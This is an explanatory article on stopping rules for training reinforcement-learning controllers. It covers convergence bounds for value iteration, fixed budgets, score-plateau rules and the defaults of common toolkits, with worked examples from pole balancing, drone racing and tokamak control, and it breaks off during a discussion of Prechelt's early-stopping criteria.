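# When to stop training a learned controller: time limits, score plateaus and the decision to trust it

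## What it means for a learning process to have converged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program observes a system, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers use this method to train controllers for machines such as robot arms and drones. The training has no natural end point, so somebody has to decide when to stop it.

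Most practitioners stop training after a fixed amount of time or experience (a budget rule) or when a test score no longer improves (a plateau rule). They often then write that training "converged". In mathematics, a sequence converges when its terms get as close as one likes to some limit and stay that close. In accounts of training, the word is used for at least four different claims, only one of which is about how good the controller is.

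### Balancing a pole

The usual teaching example is a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. Gymnasium, a software library of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, includes a version called *Cart Pole*, which follows an older design by Barto, Sutton and Anderson. The controller observes the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. Each attempt, or episode, begins with all four at small random values. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* guide treats a fall as failure and the 500-step limit as merely running out of time.

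The policy is the function that maps what the system observes to the action it takes. Here the policy takes in four numbers and returns "left" or "right". If a neural network computes the policy, training consists of changing the network's adjustable numbers, called its parameters.

The return is the total reward from one episode. For the pole, it equals the number of steps the episode lasted, so it cannot exceed 500. Many methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return for a pole that never fell would be 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 100.

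A single return depends on the random starting position, so practitioners score a policy with an evaluation function, usually the mean return over several test episodes. They also save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the network's initial parameters and the starting positions. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with very different policies.

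### Four claims behind one word

Suppose the pole controller's score has stayed flat for the last ten checks, and its developer reports that training has converged. The developer could mean any of these:

- The parameters have stopped moving.
- The score has stopped rising.
- The behaviour has stopped changing, so that the policy picks the same action in every situation as it did at earlier checkpoints.
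- The policy is near the best attainable. In other words its optimality gap, the difference in expected return between the best attainable policy and this one, is small.

Some of these follow from others. If the parameters stop changing, the policy remains the same function, so its behaviour stops changing too. If the behaviour stops changing and the physics of the cart and pole stay the same, the expected return is constant, although the measured score will still vary between batches of test episodes.

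The parameters can keep changing after the behaviour has settled, and the behaviour can keep changing after the score has levelled off. Suppose a network computes one number for "left" and one for "right" and picks the larger. Doubling both numbers changes the parameters but not the decisions. Similarly, one policy may keep the cart in the middle of the track while another lets it wander, yet both can balance the pole for 500 steps. Training could move from one policy to the other without changing the score.

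A policy or its score can stop changing without the policy being good. Many training programs reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, on a fixed schedule. Once it reaches zero, the parameters stop changing, regardless of how good the policy is. Learning can also get stuck. A policy that always pushes left drops the pole within a few steps, and so do nearly all slight variations of it, so a learner that tries small variations finds no improvement. Premature convergence means settling on a policy clearly worse than one the same learner could still have reached. *Guaranteed Globally Optimal Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Bijl, 2012), a thesis that uses a cart and pendulum as a test case, lists the possible outcomes for a self-learning controller: it may learn the right behaviour, settle on a sub-optimal or plainly wrong one, or never settle.

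A small optimality gap implies only that the expected return can't rise much further. The parameters may keep drifting among equally good policies, and the next update may ruin the current one.

A policy with no optimality gap can still be unsafe. For example, a policy could hold the pole upright while the cart drifts right by 0.004 units per step. After 500 steps, the cart would be about 2 units from the centre and the policy would have earned the highest return the task allows. The cart would pass the limit at around step 600, but the evaluation can't detect this because every episode ends first. Average returns can also hide failures. Gymnasium's documentation gives the task's reward threshold as 475 in one version and 500 in another. A policy that balances the pole for the full 500 steps in nineteen episodes out of twenty, and drops it at once in the other, reaches a mean of 475. Whether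 that failure rate is acceptable depends on the real system the task represents.

### Where a small change does carry a guarantee

If a problem has finitely many states and actions, and the programmer knows the reward and probability of every outcome of every action, then the policy is provably close to optimal once the numbers have almost stopped changing. Mathematicians call such a problem a finite Markov decision process.

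Value iteration solves it with a table that holds one number per state, an estimate of the discounted return available from there. One sweep recomputes every entry:

new V(s) = the largest, over all actions a, of R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) V(s′)

Here R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward, T(s,a,s′) is the probability of landing in state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The greedy policy for the table then takes the action with the largest value in each state.

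Let d be the largest change to any entry in the latest sweep. Each sweep multiplies the values of the next states by γ, so the following sweep can change no entry by more than γd, the one after that by no more than γ²d, and so on. The remaining changes to any entry add up to at most γd/(1−γ), so the current table is within that distance of the optimal one. A similar argument shows that the greedy policy's actual return is within the same distance of the table's values. Adding the two distances shows that the greedy policy loses at most 2γd/(1−γ) against the optimal policy, whatever the starting state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) recommend this bound as a stopping test.

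To guarantee a loss of at most ε, one therefore stops when d falls below ε(1−γ)/(2γ). The resulting policy is called ε-optimal.

If each step earns at most 1 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the threshold for the largest change in a sweep is 0.1 × 0.01 / 1.98, or about 0.0005. Stopping at a change of 0.01, which looks negligible next to 100, guarantees only that the loss is at most 1.98, almost twenty times the intended limit. Getting from 0.01 down to 0.0005 takes at most about 300 more sweeps, since each sweep shrinks the largest change by at least 1%. With γ = 0.999, the same change of 0.01 would bound the loss only at 19.98, so a tolerance can't be interpreted without knowing the discount factor.

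A test of how evenly the table's entries change can stop the process earlier. If every entry rises by exactly the same amount, the ranking of the actions stays the same and the greedy policy is already optimal. *Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms* (2025) therefore includes a test on the span of the change, meaning the largest change minus the smallest, with a threshold of ε(1−γ)/γ, or about 0.001 in the example.

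These bounds describe the worst case. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore point out that the greedy policy is often optimal long before the values converge. However, a policy that stays the same for a few sweeps of value iteration may still change later.

Policy iteration, which works on the policy directly, does reach a definite end. It calculates the exact value of the current policy in every state by solving a set of linear equations, then switches to a better action wherever there is one. When no switch improves anything, the policy is optimal and the algorithm may stop. This must happen eventually, because the number of possible policies is finite and every round before the last makes a strict improvement. However, the algorithm as first printed in *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, may never terminate, because it can switch back and forth between two equally good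 policies. The chapter sets this problem as an exercise. To avoid it, the program has to keep the old action when there is a tie.

Without discounting, a small change between sweeps of value iteration no longer guarantees that the values are close to correct, even when the problem is finite and fully known. Engineers who verify systems often face this case because they want the undiscounted probability that a system ever reaches some state. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a small example in which the correct answer is 0.75. Quatmann and Katoen ran two standard verification programs, PRISM and Storm, on it with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497. The values rise by tiny amounts over a very large number of sweeps, and no discount factor limits how much those amounts add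 up to.

The remedy is to compute an upper bound alongside the lower one and stop when the two nearly meet. On Quatmann and Katoen's example, this took roughly 300,000 iterations. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular verification programs had no sound stopping test until about a decade earlier. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reports that the simple test did deliver the stated accuracy on most case studies up to then. However, a user cannot tell from a run whether the test has delivered that accuracy.

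Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the loss in return, and an engineer may want other properties too. Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2026), in *Value iteration with stopping criterion*, ask whether the final policy also stabilises the system, meaning that it brings the system to its target and holds it there. On a test system with two state variables, value iteration stopped after 16 iterations with a constant tolerance of 0.01. For a constant tolerance, their theorem guarantees only that the system will settle near the target, and nearer for smaller tolerances. With a tolerance proportional to the system's distance from the target, value iteration took 32 iterations, and the theorem guarantees exponentially fast convergence to the target itself.

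### What sampling and neural networks take away

Most learned controllers come from problems where nobody knows the probabilities. The learner has to try an action, see what happens, and correct its estimate a little. A common form of the update, for an action a in a state s that led to reward r and next state s′, is:

new Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ × (the best Q available in s′) − Q(s,a) ]

Q(s,a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s, and α is the learning rate. The size of the change now depends on α as much as on how wrong the estimate is. With α = 0.0001, a discrepancy of 5 in the square brackets moves the estimate by 0.0005, right at the threshold from the worked example. If the learner never tries an action, the estimate for that action never changes, however wrong it is. Because outcomes are random, estimates keep fluctuating even around correct values.

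Convergence theorems for this kind of learning require that the learner update every state-action pair infinitely often and that the learning rate fall slowly (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore). Both conditions describe an endless run, so they do not identify a finite time at which it would be safe to stop.

The convergence argument weakens further when a neural network estimates the values. The pole's four observations vary continuously, so there is no table to sweep and no way to compute the largest change over all states. A network also shares its parameters across states, so correcting the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others. The proof for value iteration requires every sweep to shrink the remaining error by the factor γ, which may not happen if correcting one state's estimate makes another's worse. Bijl names several causes: value estimates that are too high, wrong generalisation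 between states, networks that cannot represent the true values, and errors that grow because the learner builds each estimate on other estimates.

The stopping test for policy iteration can also fail when values are approximate. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, describe policy oscillation, in which an algorithm cycles among policies indefinitely and so never produces the same policy twice in a row. More recent theoretical work by Granzotto and colleagues assumes error-free computation and a system without randomness. They leave relaxing both assumptions to future work, but they take their numerical results to suggest that the findings stay relevant when the computation contains errors.

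### Two grasping policies, both "converged"

A robotics experiment shows what "converged" can mean when the guarantees no longer hold. Hu and Ye (2025), in *Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Grasping under Observation Uncertainties*, trained a simulated robot hand to hold objects whose reported position was slightly wrong. One policy received signals from touch sensors on the hand, and the other did not. Both learned with Proximal Policy Optimization, a popular method that restrains how much each update changes the policy. The reward function credited fingertip contact and penalized moving the hand and fingers, as well as shifting or turning the object.

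With touch, the reward swung between −300 and 150 for the first 200,000 training steps, improved until about step 400,000, and then stayed between 100 and 150. Without touch, the improvement lasted from step 200,000 to almost 1.2 million, and the reward ended between 0 and 50. Hu and Ye call the last stretch of both runs a convergence plateau, and state that both satisfy the same criterion:

max over Δ ≥ 1k of | (R_{t+i} − R_t) / R_t | < 0.05

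The paper does not define i or connect it to Δ. The most likely reading is that the reward R must stay within 5% of its value at step t for at least 1,000 steps after t.

On that reading, rewards that range over the reported bands cannot meet the 5% limit. A move from 100 to 150 is a change of 50%, and a move from 150 to 100 is a change of 33%. In the upper band, 5% either way allows a total spread of at most 15 points, but the band is 50 points wide. The limit is even tighter in the lower band, where a reward of 50 may move by less than 2.5 points and a reward of 1 by less than 0.05. At a reward of 0, the formula divides by zero. The bands alone do not establish the claim, though it could still be true if they are loose outer limits and the curves inside them were much narrower, or if Hu and Ye applied the formula to a smoothed average.

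The formula has another weakness. It measures change relative to the size of the reward, whose zero point is arbitrary. Adding 2,000 points to every reward on the curve would not make any policy better or worse relative to the others. But the bands would then run from 2,100 to 2,150 and from 2,000 to 2,050, and both would pass the 5% test.

Here, then, "converged" means at most that two scores stopped rising. We can't tell from this how close either policy is to the best attainable. The best policy with touch must be at least as good as the best without, since a controller can always ignore a sensor, so the two runs may have different ceilings. The plateau between 0 and 50 may be the highest score a hand without touch can earn, or training may have converged prematurely. The height of the plateau is also a poor guide to whether the hand holds the object, which is what a user would care about.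 In simulated trials on four shapes, the policy with touch succeeded 92% to 96% of the time and the policy without it 82% to 89%. On the ellipsoid, the two differed by three percentage points.

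## Stopping after a fixed time or amount of experience

Under a budget rule, the developer picks an amount of training, such as ten hours or a million steps, before training starts and stops when it is reached, whether or not the policy has converged. Researchers who compare learning methods can give each method the same amount. However, budgets that are equal in one unit can be very unequal in another, and none of the usual units measures how much the policy has learned.

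### What each unit holds constant

An environment step is one round in which the policy observes the system, acts and receives a reward. An update is one change to the network's parameters, usually based on many steps. Compute is the amount of arithmetic the computers perform.

| Unit of the budget | What it holds constant | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock hours | How long people wait and how long the machines are busy | The amount of experience, which depends on the hardware and the simulator |
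| Updates | How many times the parameters change | The amount of experience behind each change |
| Environment steps | How many actions the learner tries | The hours and the arithmetic each step takes |
| Episodes | How many attempts the learner makes | The number of steps, because attempts vary in length |
| Compute | The total arithmetic | How the developer divides it between simulation, network size and updates |

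A limit in hours is the easiest to plan with, but the amount of experience collected in an hour depends on the simulator's speed. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a racing drone's controller on 100 million simulated steps in 50 minutes on one workstation. At that rate, an hour of training covers 120 million steps. With a simulator half as fast, it would cover 60 million if simulation took up all the training time.

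In practice, the computer also spends time on updates. If simulation and updates each take half the time, halving the simulator's speed makes an hour's work take an hour and a half, which reduces the experience gathered per hour by a third rather than by half. Some systems run simulation and updates in parallel on separate machines and reuse stored data. In these systems, halving the simulator's speed can leave the pace of updates unchanged, so the learner makes twice as many updates for each new step.

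Simulators differ in speed for reasons unrelated to how hard the task is to learn. The drone's controller received estimates of its position and of the next gate's location instead of camera images, so the simulator didn't need to render realistic scenes. De Croon (2023), in *Drone-racing champions outpaced by AI*, gives this as a reason the drone could learn in around 50 minutes.

A budget in steps does not depend on speed, but a step can cover very different lengths of time. A controller that makes 10,000 decisions per second completes a million steps in 100 seconds of simulated operation.

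Episodes are a poor unit for setting a training limit when failure ends an attempt early, because a weak policy then gets less practice than a strong one, though it needs more. In the pole-balancing task, a policy that falls after ten steps gets only 10,000 steps of experience from 1,000 episodes, while one that never falls gets 500,000.

Measuring training by compute takes the size of the network into account. Doubling the number of parameters roughly doubles the arithmetic for each decision and each update, so a fixed amount of compute allows about half as many decisions and updates.

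Two training runs with the same settings and number of steps can still differ. Large systems often use an actor-learner design, in which many programs (the actors) collect experience while another (the learner) updates the policy. *Cleanba* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2023) shows that the typical version of this design can give irreproducible results even when the researcher controls all the settings. If the actors and learner each run at their own pace, the speed of the machines affects how out of date the actors' policy is when they collect each batch of data.

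### What a budget rule does well

Many learners never reach an optimal policy, so waiting for one could mean training forever. A budget limits the time or experience that training uses, which is why developers often add one as a cap on a plateau rule.

A limit works only if the software can enforce it. Ray, a package for running training jobs, lets users set a limit in seconds or iterations for each run, or in seconds for a whole experiment. Ray checks the elapsed time when the training program reports its progress, so it can't stop a program that hangs between reports. Ray's documentation suggests building a separate time limit into the training loop.

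Under a budget rule, a lucky score also has no effect on when training ends. Suppose a developer instead stops training the pole controller as soon as it balances for the full 500 steps in each of five test episodes. A policy that drops the pole in one episode out of ten will pass this test 59% of the time. If the policy stays the same for three checks, it has a 93% chance of passing at least once.

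Bad luck can also mislead a developer. In *Performance Dynamics and Termination Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, Kuang (2019) analyses a learner that gives up as soon as its bad rewards equal or outnumber its good ones. In the model, a full run contains k times as many good rewards as bad ones, in random order, so giving up is always a mistake. With probability 1/(k+1), the first reward is bad and the learner gives up at once. By symmetry, it is equally likely to get a good reward first and give up later, when the bad rewards catch up. The total chance of giving up is therefore 2/(k+1), which is 67% when good rewards are twice as common as bad ones and 33% when they are five times as common.

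In this simple model, all rewards have the same size, and their order has nothing to do with learning. In real training, bad rewards tend to come early, which would probably make this rule even worse. A budget that covers the whole run avoids the error because early rewards can't end the run.

A fixed training budget makes comparisons between methods fairer. If a researcher stops one method when its score peaks and another after an hour, the difference in scores may come from the stopping rules rather than the methods. A known end point also lets the developer schedule reductions in the learning rate, although these reductions can themselves flatten the score curve.

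These advantages depend on fixing the budget beforehand and keeping to it. A developer who adds another million steps whenever the result looks disappointing is using the score to decide when to stop, but without a written rule.

### One budget for runs that learn at different speeds

The main objection to a budget rule is that elapsed time does not measure what a run has learned. Runs of the same method on the same task can need very different amounts of experience.

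Suppose the number of steps needed to learn a task varies log-normally across seeds, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of 1 million steps and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the natural logarithm. Half of all runs then need more than 1 million steps.

A budget of 2 million steps, twice the median, stops about 19% of runs too soon. Doubling the median adds ln 2, or 0.69, on the logarithmic scale. This is 0.87 standard deviations, and about 19% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The developer needs about 3.7 million steps to reduce the share to 5%. Reducing it to 1% requires a budget 2.33 standard deviations above the median, which is e^(2.33 × 0.8) million, or about 6.4 million steps. With that budget, the median run continues for 5.4 million steps after it has learned the task.

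If the developer needs only one good policy, several short runs may use the same experience better than one long run. Three runs of 2 million steps use 6 million steps, and the chance that all three stop too soon is 0.19 cubed, or about 0.7%. One run of 6.4 million steps has a 1% chance of stopping too soon. However, with several runs the developer needs a reliable test to tell which ones succeeded, because the length of a run doesn't show this.

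In a real project, nobody knows the median or the spread in advance. According to Ray's documentation, the ideal duration can be hard to determine beforehand. Trial runs help less than one might expect. In the example, there is a 34% chance that five trial runs all learn the task within 2 million steps. A developer who saw that result could easily conclude that 2 million steps were enough for nearly every run, but that limit would cut off almost one in five.

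The log-normal curve also assumes that every run learns the task eventually. If 3% of runs converge prematurely and never recover, no budget can bring the failure rate below 3%.

### How long builders of real controllers train

Published accounts of controllers that worked on real machines usually report how long training took. They rarely explain why it ended when it did.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies to control all 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Switzerland. Their simulator calculates how the plasma evolves, which makes it much slower than most simulators in reinforcement learning. They ran 5,000 copies in parallel. Training generally took one to three days, equivalent to running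 a single copy for 14 to 41 years.

Some runs with complex targets took longer than three days. The article gives no stopping rule and doesn't explain whether the team gave those runs a larger budget from the start or extended them after looking at the results. The team monitored the policy's quality during training and used the final version. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a follow-up, lists the time needed to learn new tasks among the method's drawbacks and aims to reduce it.

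Kaufmann and colleagues first trained their drone-racing policy in simulation for 100 million steps, but their paper gives no reason for choosing that number. They then flew the drone for about 50 seconds in total, used the recordings to make the simulator more realistic, and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. The drone raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races.

In simulation, a second round of this fine-tuning changed the lap time by only 0.02 ± 0.02 seconds and the distance from the gate centres by 0.09 ± 0.08 metres. By comparison, the drone and the human pilots differed by 0.16 seconds over a single lap. This is a good reason not to fine-tune a third time, but it does not show that 100 million steps was the right length for the original training, or 20 million for each round of fine-tuning.

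Other drone controllers have needed even less time. *Reaching the limit in autonomous racing* reports better-than-human control after minutes of training on a standard workstation.

Loon, a company that used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access, trained a controller to keep its balloons near a chosen location. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes a learner that used tens of millions of hours of simulated flight, or more than a thousand years. An early version took a few weeks to build.

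Candido, who was Loon's chief technology officer, explains why the team moved on to real flights but not why training stopped there. The team wanted to match the existing controller, which engineers had refined over many years, and the learned controller did much better than it on their simulated benchmark. After a first flight over Peru, they tested a later version over the Pacific for 39 days and almost 3,000 flight hours. Beating the old controller was a sensible reason to start flight tests, but a policy can do that long before it stops improving.

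Hu and Ye (2025) give a convergence criterion for their grasping experiment, which they ran only in simulation, but the rewards they report do not show that the runs met it.

These training lengths are a weak guide for anyone starting a new project. Each worked for one task, one simulator and one set of machines. Someone who copies the drone's 50 minutes with a simulator half as fast may get only half the experience. Teams also tend to publish the controllers that succeeded, so we can learn little from the reported lengths about how often a run of the same length fails.

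### Why the best method can depend on the budget

The seed example also shows how a longer budget can reverse a comparison. Suppose we compare the method from that example, A, with a method B that has a higher median, 1.2 million steps, but varies less between seeds, with a log standard deviation of 0.3. After 1 million steps, A has learned the task in 50% of runs and B in only 27%. After 2 million, the figures are 81% for A and 96% for B. B overtakes A at about 1.34 million steps. Two researchers could run both methods correctly and still recommend different ones because they chose different budgets.

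Something similar can happen in real training. Standard configurations of Proximal Policy Optimization, the method behind the grasping policies, level off after less than ten billion steps in Kinetix, a demanding two-dimensional physics simulation. The same method keeps improving up to a trillion steps when more than a million copies of the environment run in parallel. A comparison that ended at five billion steps couldn't show this advantage.

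Even without a reversal, the budget can change the apparent size of a difference. If both policies in the grasping experiment had been stopped at 400,000 steps, the one with touch sensors would have just levelled off, while the one without them would have been only a fifth of the way through its period of improvement. Part of the gap would then have reflected slower learning, but a reader could easily have attributed all of it to the missing sensors.

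The ranking of training setups can also depend on whether training is measured in elapsed time or compute. Degrave and colleagues varied the number of simulators they used for learning to stabilise a basic plasma, and a much smaller number gave similar performance with moderately longer training. The larger number is faster, but the smaller number may use less compute. For example, if a tenth of the simulators took twice as long, they would use only a fifth of the total simulation time.

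If the task changes later, extra training can hurt performance. Sefrin, Radons and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* that a well-trained learner often does worse after a sudden change than one with little or no training, because it has to unlearn its old behaviour. A method that learns faster can therefore fall behind a slower one after the change, and a comparison that ends before any change would not show this.

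### Why developers stop training language models early

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Their developers often stop training while the prediction error is still falling, because training a larger network for less time can produce a better model with the same compute.

A simplified formula shows why. Let N be the size of the network and D the amount of training text, both in arbitrary units. Suppose that the error, above a minimum that no model can beat, is 1/N + 1/D. A larger network needs more arithmetic for each piece of text, so the cost of training is roughly N × D. With a budget of 100, the developer could choose any of these:

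| Network size N | Training text D | Error at the end of the budget | Error with unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

The smallest network has nearly converged, but its error is five times that of the middle one. The middle network is the best choice for this budget, even though further training could halve its error. The largest could eventually beat both, but it has been trained on too little text. Real error curves have different shapes but involve the same trade-off.

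Training the middle network for longer is also a poor use of extra compute. With ten times the compute, it could train on 100 units of text and reach an error of 0.11. A new network of size 32, trained on about 32 units of text, would use the same amount of compute and reach an error of about 0.06.

Developers call a network size and training length "compute-optimal" when together they give the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute. That amount includes only the compute used in training. A developer who expects many people to use the model may prefer to train a smaller network for longer, because it will need less compute each time it runs.

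The argument is harder to apply to a controller that has to react quickly. Degrave and colleagues' tokamak controller had 50 microseconds to compute each action, which limited the size of its policy network. The network that estimated returns could be larger because it was used only during training and did not have to run on the machine. But once the policy network is as large as the hardware allows, stopping while the policy is still improving gives up the remaining improvement, and the developer can't use the time saved to train a larger policy network.

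## Stopping when the evaluation score stops improving

A plateau rule, unlike a budget rule, can give slow runs more time than fast ones, but the developer has to decide how large an improvement must be to count and how long to wait for one. A small change to either setting can make training stop much earlier or later.

### Thresholds, patience and relative change

The simplest rule that uses the score is a threshold. Training stops at the first check t where

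S(t) ≥ c

Here S(t) is the score and c is a threshold the developer chose beforehand. This isn't strictly a plateau rule, because the score may still be rising steeply when it passes c. A threshold makes sense when the developer knows which score is good enough and has little use for a higher one. If the learner can't reach c, the rule never ends the run, so it also needs a training budget.

When each trial either succeeds or fails, the developer can count successes instead. *Leveraging Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Effective Policy Adoption and Validation* (Kuang and Leung, 2019) compares stopping after m successes in a row with stopping after m successes in total. If every trial succeeds independently with probability p, m in a row takes (1 − p^m) / ((1 − p)p^m) trials on average, while m in total takes m/p. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time needs about 411 trials to produce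 ten successes in a row and 17 to produce ten in total. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, the figures are about 19 and 11.

Kuang and Leung favour the stricter rule for critical systems such as aircraft. Under this rule, a mediocre policy takes much longer to pass than a good one. But it still passes eventually, as with the repeated five-episode test, and a simulator that runs thousands of episodes in parallel completes 411 trials almost at once.

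A patience rule keeps a record B of the best score so far. A check counts as an improvement if

S(t) ≥ B + g

where g is the minimum gain, and B then moves up to the new score. Training stops after p checks in a row without an improvement. Small rises can add up under this rule, because B stays where it is until a check counts. A score that climbs steadily survives as long as it gains at least g/p per check.

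A relative-change rule compares each score with the one before it. Dixit and ElSheikh (2022), in *Robust optimal well control using an adaptive multi-grid reinforcement learning framework*, treat a policy as converged when

| S(i) − S(i−1) | / max(S(i−1), ε) < δ

holds for each of the last n checks. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The formula works only for positive scores, because a negative one is replaced by ε in the denominator and even a tiny change then looks enormous.

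Their policies control the flow through wells that flush contaminated water out of underground rock. How easily water passes through the rock is uncertain, so after every policy update they averaged the return over 16 simulated versions of the rock. They began training on a coarse simulation grid, which is fast but inaccurate, and used the rule to decide when to move to a finer one. Stopping too soon on a coarse grid does little harm because training continues on the next grid. They also capped the number of episodes on each grid.

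Moving between grids on a fixed schedule saved about 38% of the simulation time in both test cases, compared with a fixed budget on the finest grid. Adding the plateau check raised the saving to 61% in one case and 76% in the other. But Dixit and ElSheikh never tried the plateau check on the finest grid alone, so we can't tell how much of the saving depended on the coarse grids.

Dixit and ElSheikh set n = 25 and δ = 0.2. Their formula defines the change as a ratio, which would make the tolerance 20%, but their illustration of the rule plots the change in percent, which suggests 0.2%. With a tolerance of 20%, a return that rose by 1% at every update would count as flat, although it would grow by 28% over the 25 updates. The learned policies improved on opening all wells equally by less than that, about 12% in one case and 25% in the other. With a tolerance of 0.2%, the return could grow by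 at most about 5% over 25 updates and still count as flat. Dixit and ElSheikh say that they tuned these settings heuristically and that the results depend heavily on them.

An invented example shows how far apart the three rules can stop. Suppose the developer of the pole-balancing controller checks its score every 10,000 steps and gets:

60, 150, 240, 250, 262, 274, 285, 310, 300, 315, 305, 335, 410, 480, 470

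| Rule | Setting | Stops at check | Score at that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change | Below 5% for three checks in a row | 6 | 274 |
| Patience | Three checks without a gain of at least 20 | 11 | 305 |
| Threshold | At least 400 | 13 | 410 |

The relative-change rule stops first because the rises in score at checks 4 to 6 (4.2%, 4.8% and 4.6%) are each under the limit, even though together they come to 14%. The patience rule allows this slow climb to continue and stops training only when three checks in a row fail to reach 330, which is 20 above the 310 at check 8. With a patience of four, the score of 335 at check 12 would have counted as an improvement, and training would have continued, with the score reaching 480.

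The threshold did best here only because the developer happened to choose 400. A threshold of 300 would have stopped the run at check 8, and one of 490 would never have stopped it.

### What the common toolkits offer

Most developers use a stopping rule that comes with their software. Packages differ in which rules they include and which score those rules use.

MATLAB, an engineering package from MathWorks, can stop training at a threshold or a count but has no built-in plateau rule. *rlTrainingOptions* lists the signals it can use: the reward in the latest episode, the average reward or episode length over recent episodes, the number of steps or episodes so far, and a statistic from a separate evaluation. All but the last come from the training episodes. A learner often takes random actions to explore, so its training reward may understate what the policy could do without them. The average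 also mixes results from several slightly different policies.

By default, MATLAB stops training when the average length of the last five episodes reaches 500 steps, or after 500 episodes at most. It also ends every episode at 500 steps. This is a sensible test for pole balancing, since only a policy that keeps the pole up lasts that long. But if the task is to drive to a parking space and the episode ends on arrival, a policy that wanders without arriving would also produce five episodes of 500 steps, and the default rule would end training almost immediately.

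Developers who want a plateau rule in MATLAB can write a function that receives the training statistics and returns "true" when training should stop. Such a function is easy to get wrong. In *Custom StopTrainingCriteria in rlTrainingOption*, a question on the MathWorks user forum, Abdul Jalal (2024) asked how to stop at an average reward of 600 with episodes of 200 steps. The accepted answer tests whether the average reward equals exactly 600, but it should test whether the average is at least 600. An average that jumps from 599.8 to 600.3 fails the exact test, so in most tasks training would run until the maximum number of episodes.

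Stable-Baselines3, a widely used open-source library, includes a patience rule. According to its *Callbacks*, both this rule and the library's threshold rule use the mean reward on a separate test environment. By default, the library runs five test episodes every 10,000 calls, with random exploration switched off. When several copies of the training environment run in parallel, each call covers one step in every copy. With eight copies, the checks are therefore 80,000 steps apart, and the same patience setting allows eight times as many steps without improvement.

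The patience rule requires no minimum gain. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.callbacks* counts any strictly higher mean as a new best and stops training only when the number of consecutive checks without one exceeds the patience setting, so a setting of 3 stops training after four such checks. On the invented series, this rule would not have stopped training at any of the fifteen checks, because the scores of 315 and 335 both count as new bests. The library's documentation recommends the rule when the developer knows that the learning curves are "somehow well-behaved", which a developer facing a new task usually doesn't know.

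Ray lets the user apply a stopping rule to any number that the training program reports. Its simple threshold rule is meant for numbers where higher is better. If a developer sets a limit of 0.1 on an error that starts at 2, the error is already above the limit, so Ray stops training at the first report.

Ray also has a plateau rule based on spread, *TrialPlateauStopper*, which by default stops a run when the standard deviation of the last four results falls below 0.01. This default suits a measure such as accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1. Pole-balancing scores range up to 500, so the last four would have to be almost identical, and the rule would never stop the run on the invented series.

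In other tasks the same default stops too early. If a robot earns a reward only for completing its task, the first four scores may all be zero. Their standard deviation is then also zero, so Ray can end the run before the robot has succeeded once. An optional threshold on the score can prevent this. The rule can also end a run that is improving steadily. Four accuracies that rise by 0.7 percentage points each time have a standard deviation below 0.01, but ten more such steps would add seven points.

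A second version of the rule ends the whole experiment based on the results of many runs. By default, Ray stops when the standard deviation of the ten best results is below 0.001. Agreement among the best runs is somewhat better evidence than one flat curve, but runs that use the same method can all be held back by its limits.

A rule that stops training when the spread of recent scores is small enough may never trigger if the scores keep swinging up and down. The add-on library ray-tune-stoppers-contrib gives this as a reason to use its own patience rule, which by default requires a relative improvement of 1% and has a patience of six. Synalinks, another machine-learning library, also applies a patience rule to a reward, with an adjustable minimum gain.

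### Prechelt's criteria for ordinary neural networks

Patience rules were used in supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers, long before these toolkits existed. Developers keep some examples out of training as a validation set. The error on the training examples tends to keep falling, while the error on the validation set usually falls at first and later rises because the network starts to overfit, meaning that it fits peculiarities of the training examples. Ending training before overfitting does much damage is called early stopping.

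Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows that the textbook rule of stopping as soon as the validation error rises is too hasty, because the error can fall again. When he trained a network to classify samples of glass, the validation error had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at around epoch 400 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples). The lowest error came at epoch 205. Stopping at epoch 400 instead of just after the first deep minimum at epoch 45 took about seven times as long and improved the error by 1.1%.

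In the late 1990s, Prechelt compared three families of stopping criteria on small networks. All three return the version of the network with the lowest validation error so far, rather than the last one.

**Generalization loss** measures how far the validation error has risen above its lowest value so far, in percent:

GL(t) = 100 × ( E_va(t) / E_opt(t) − 1 )

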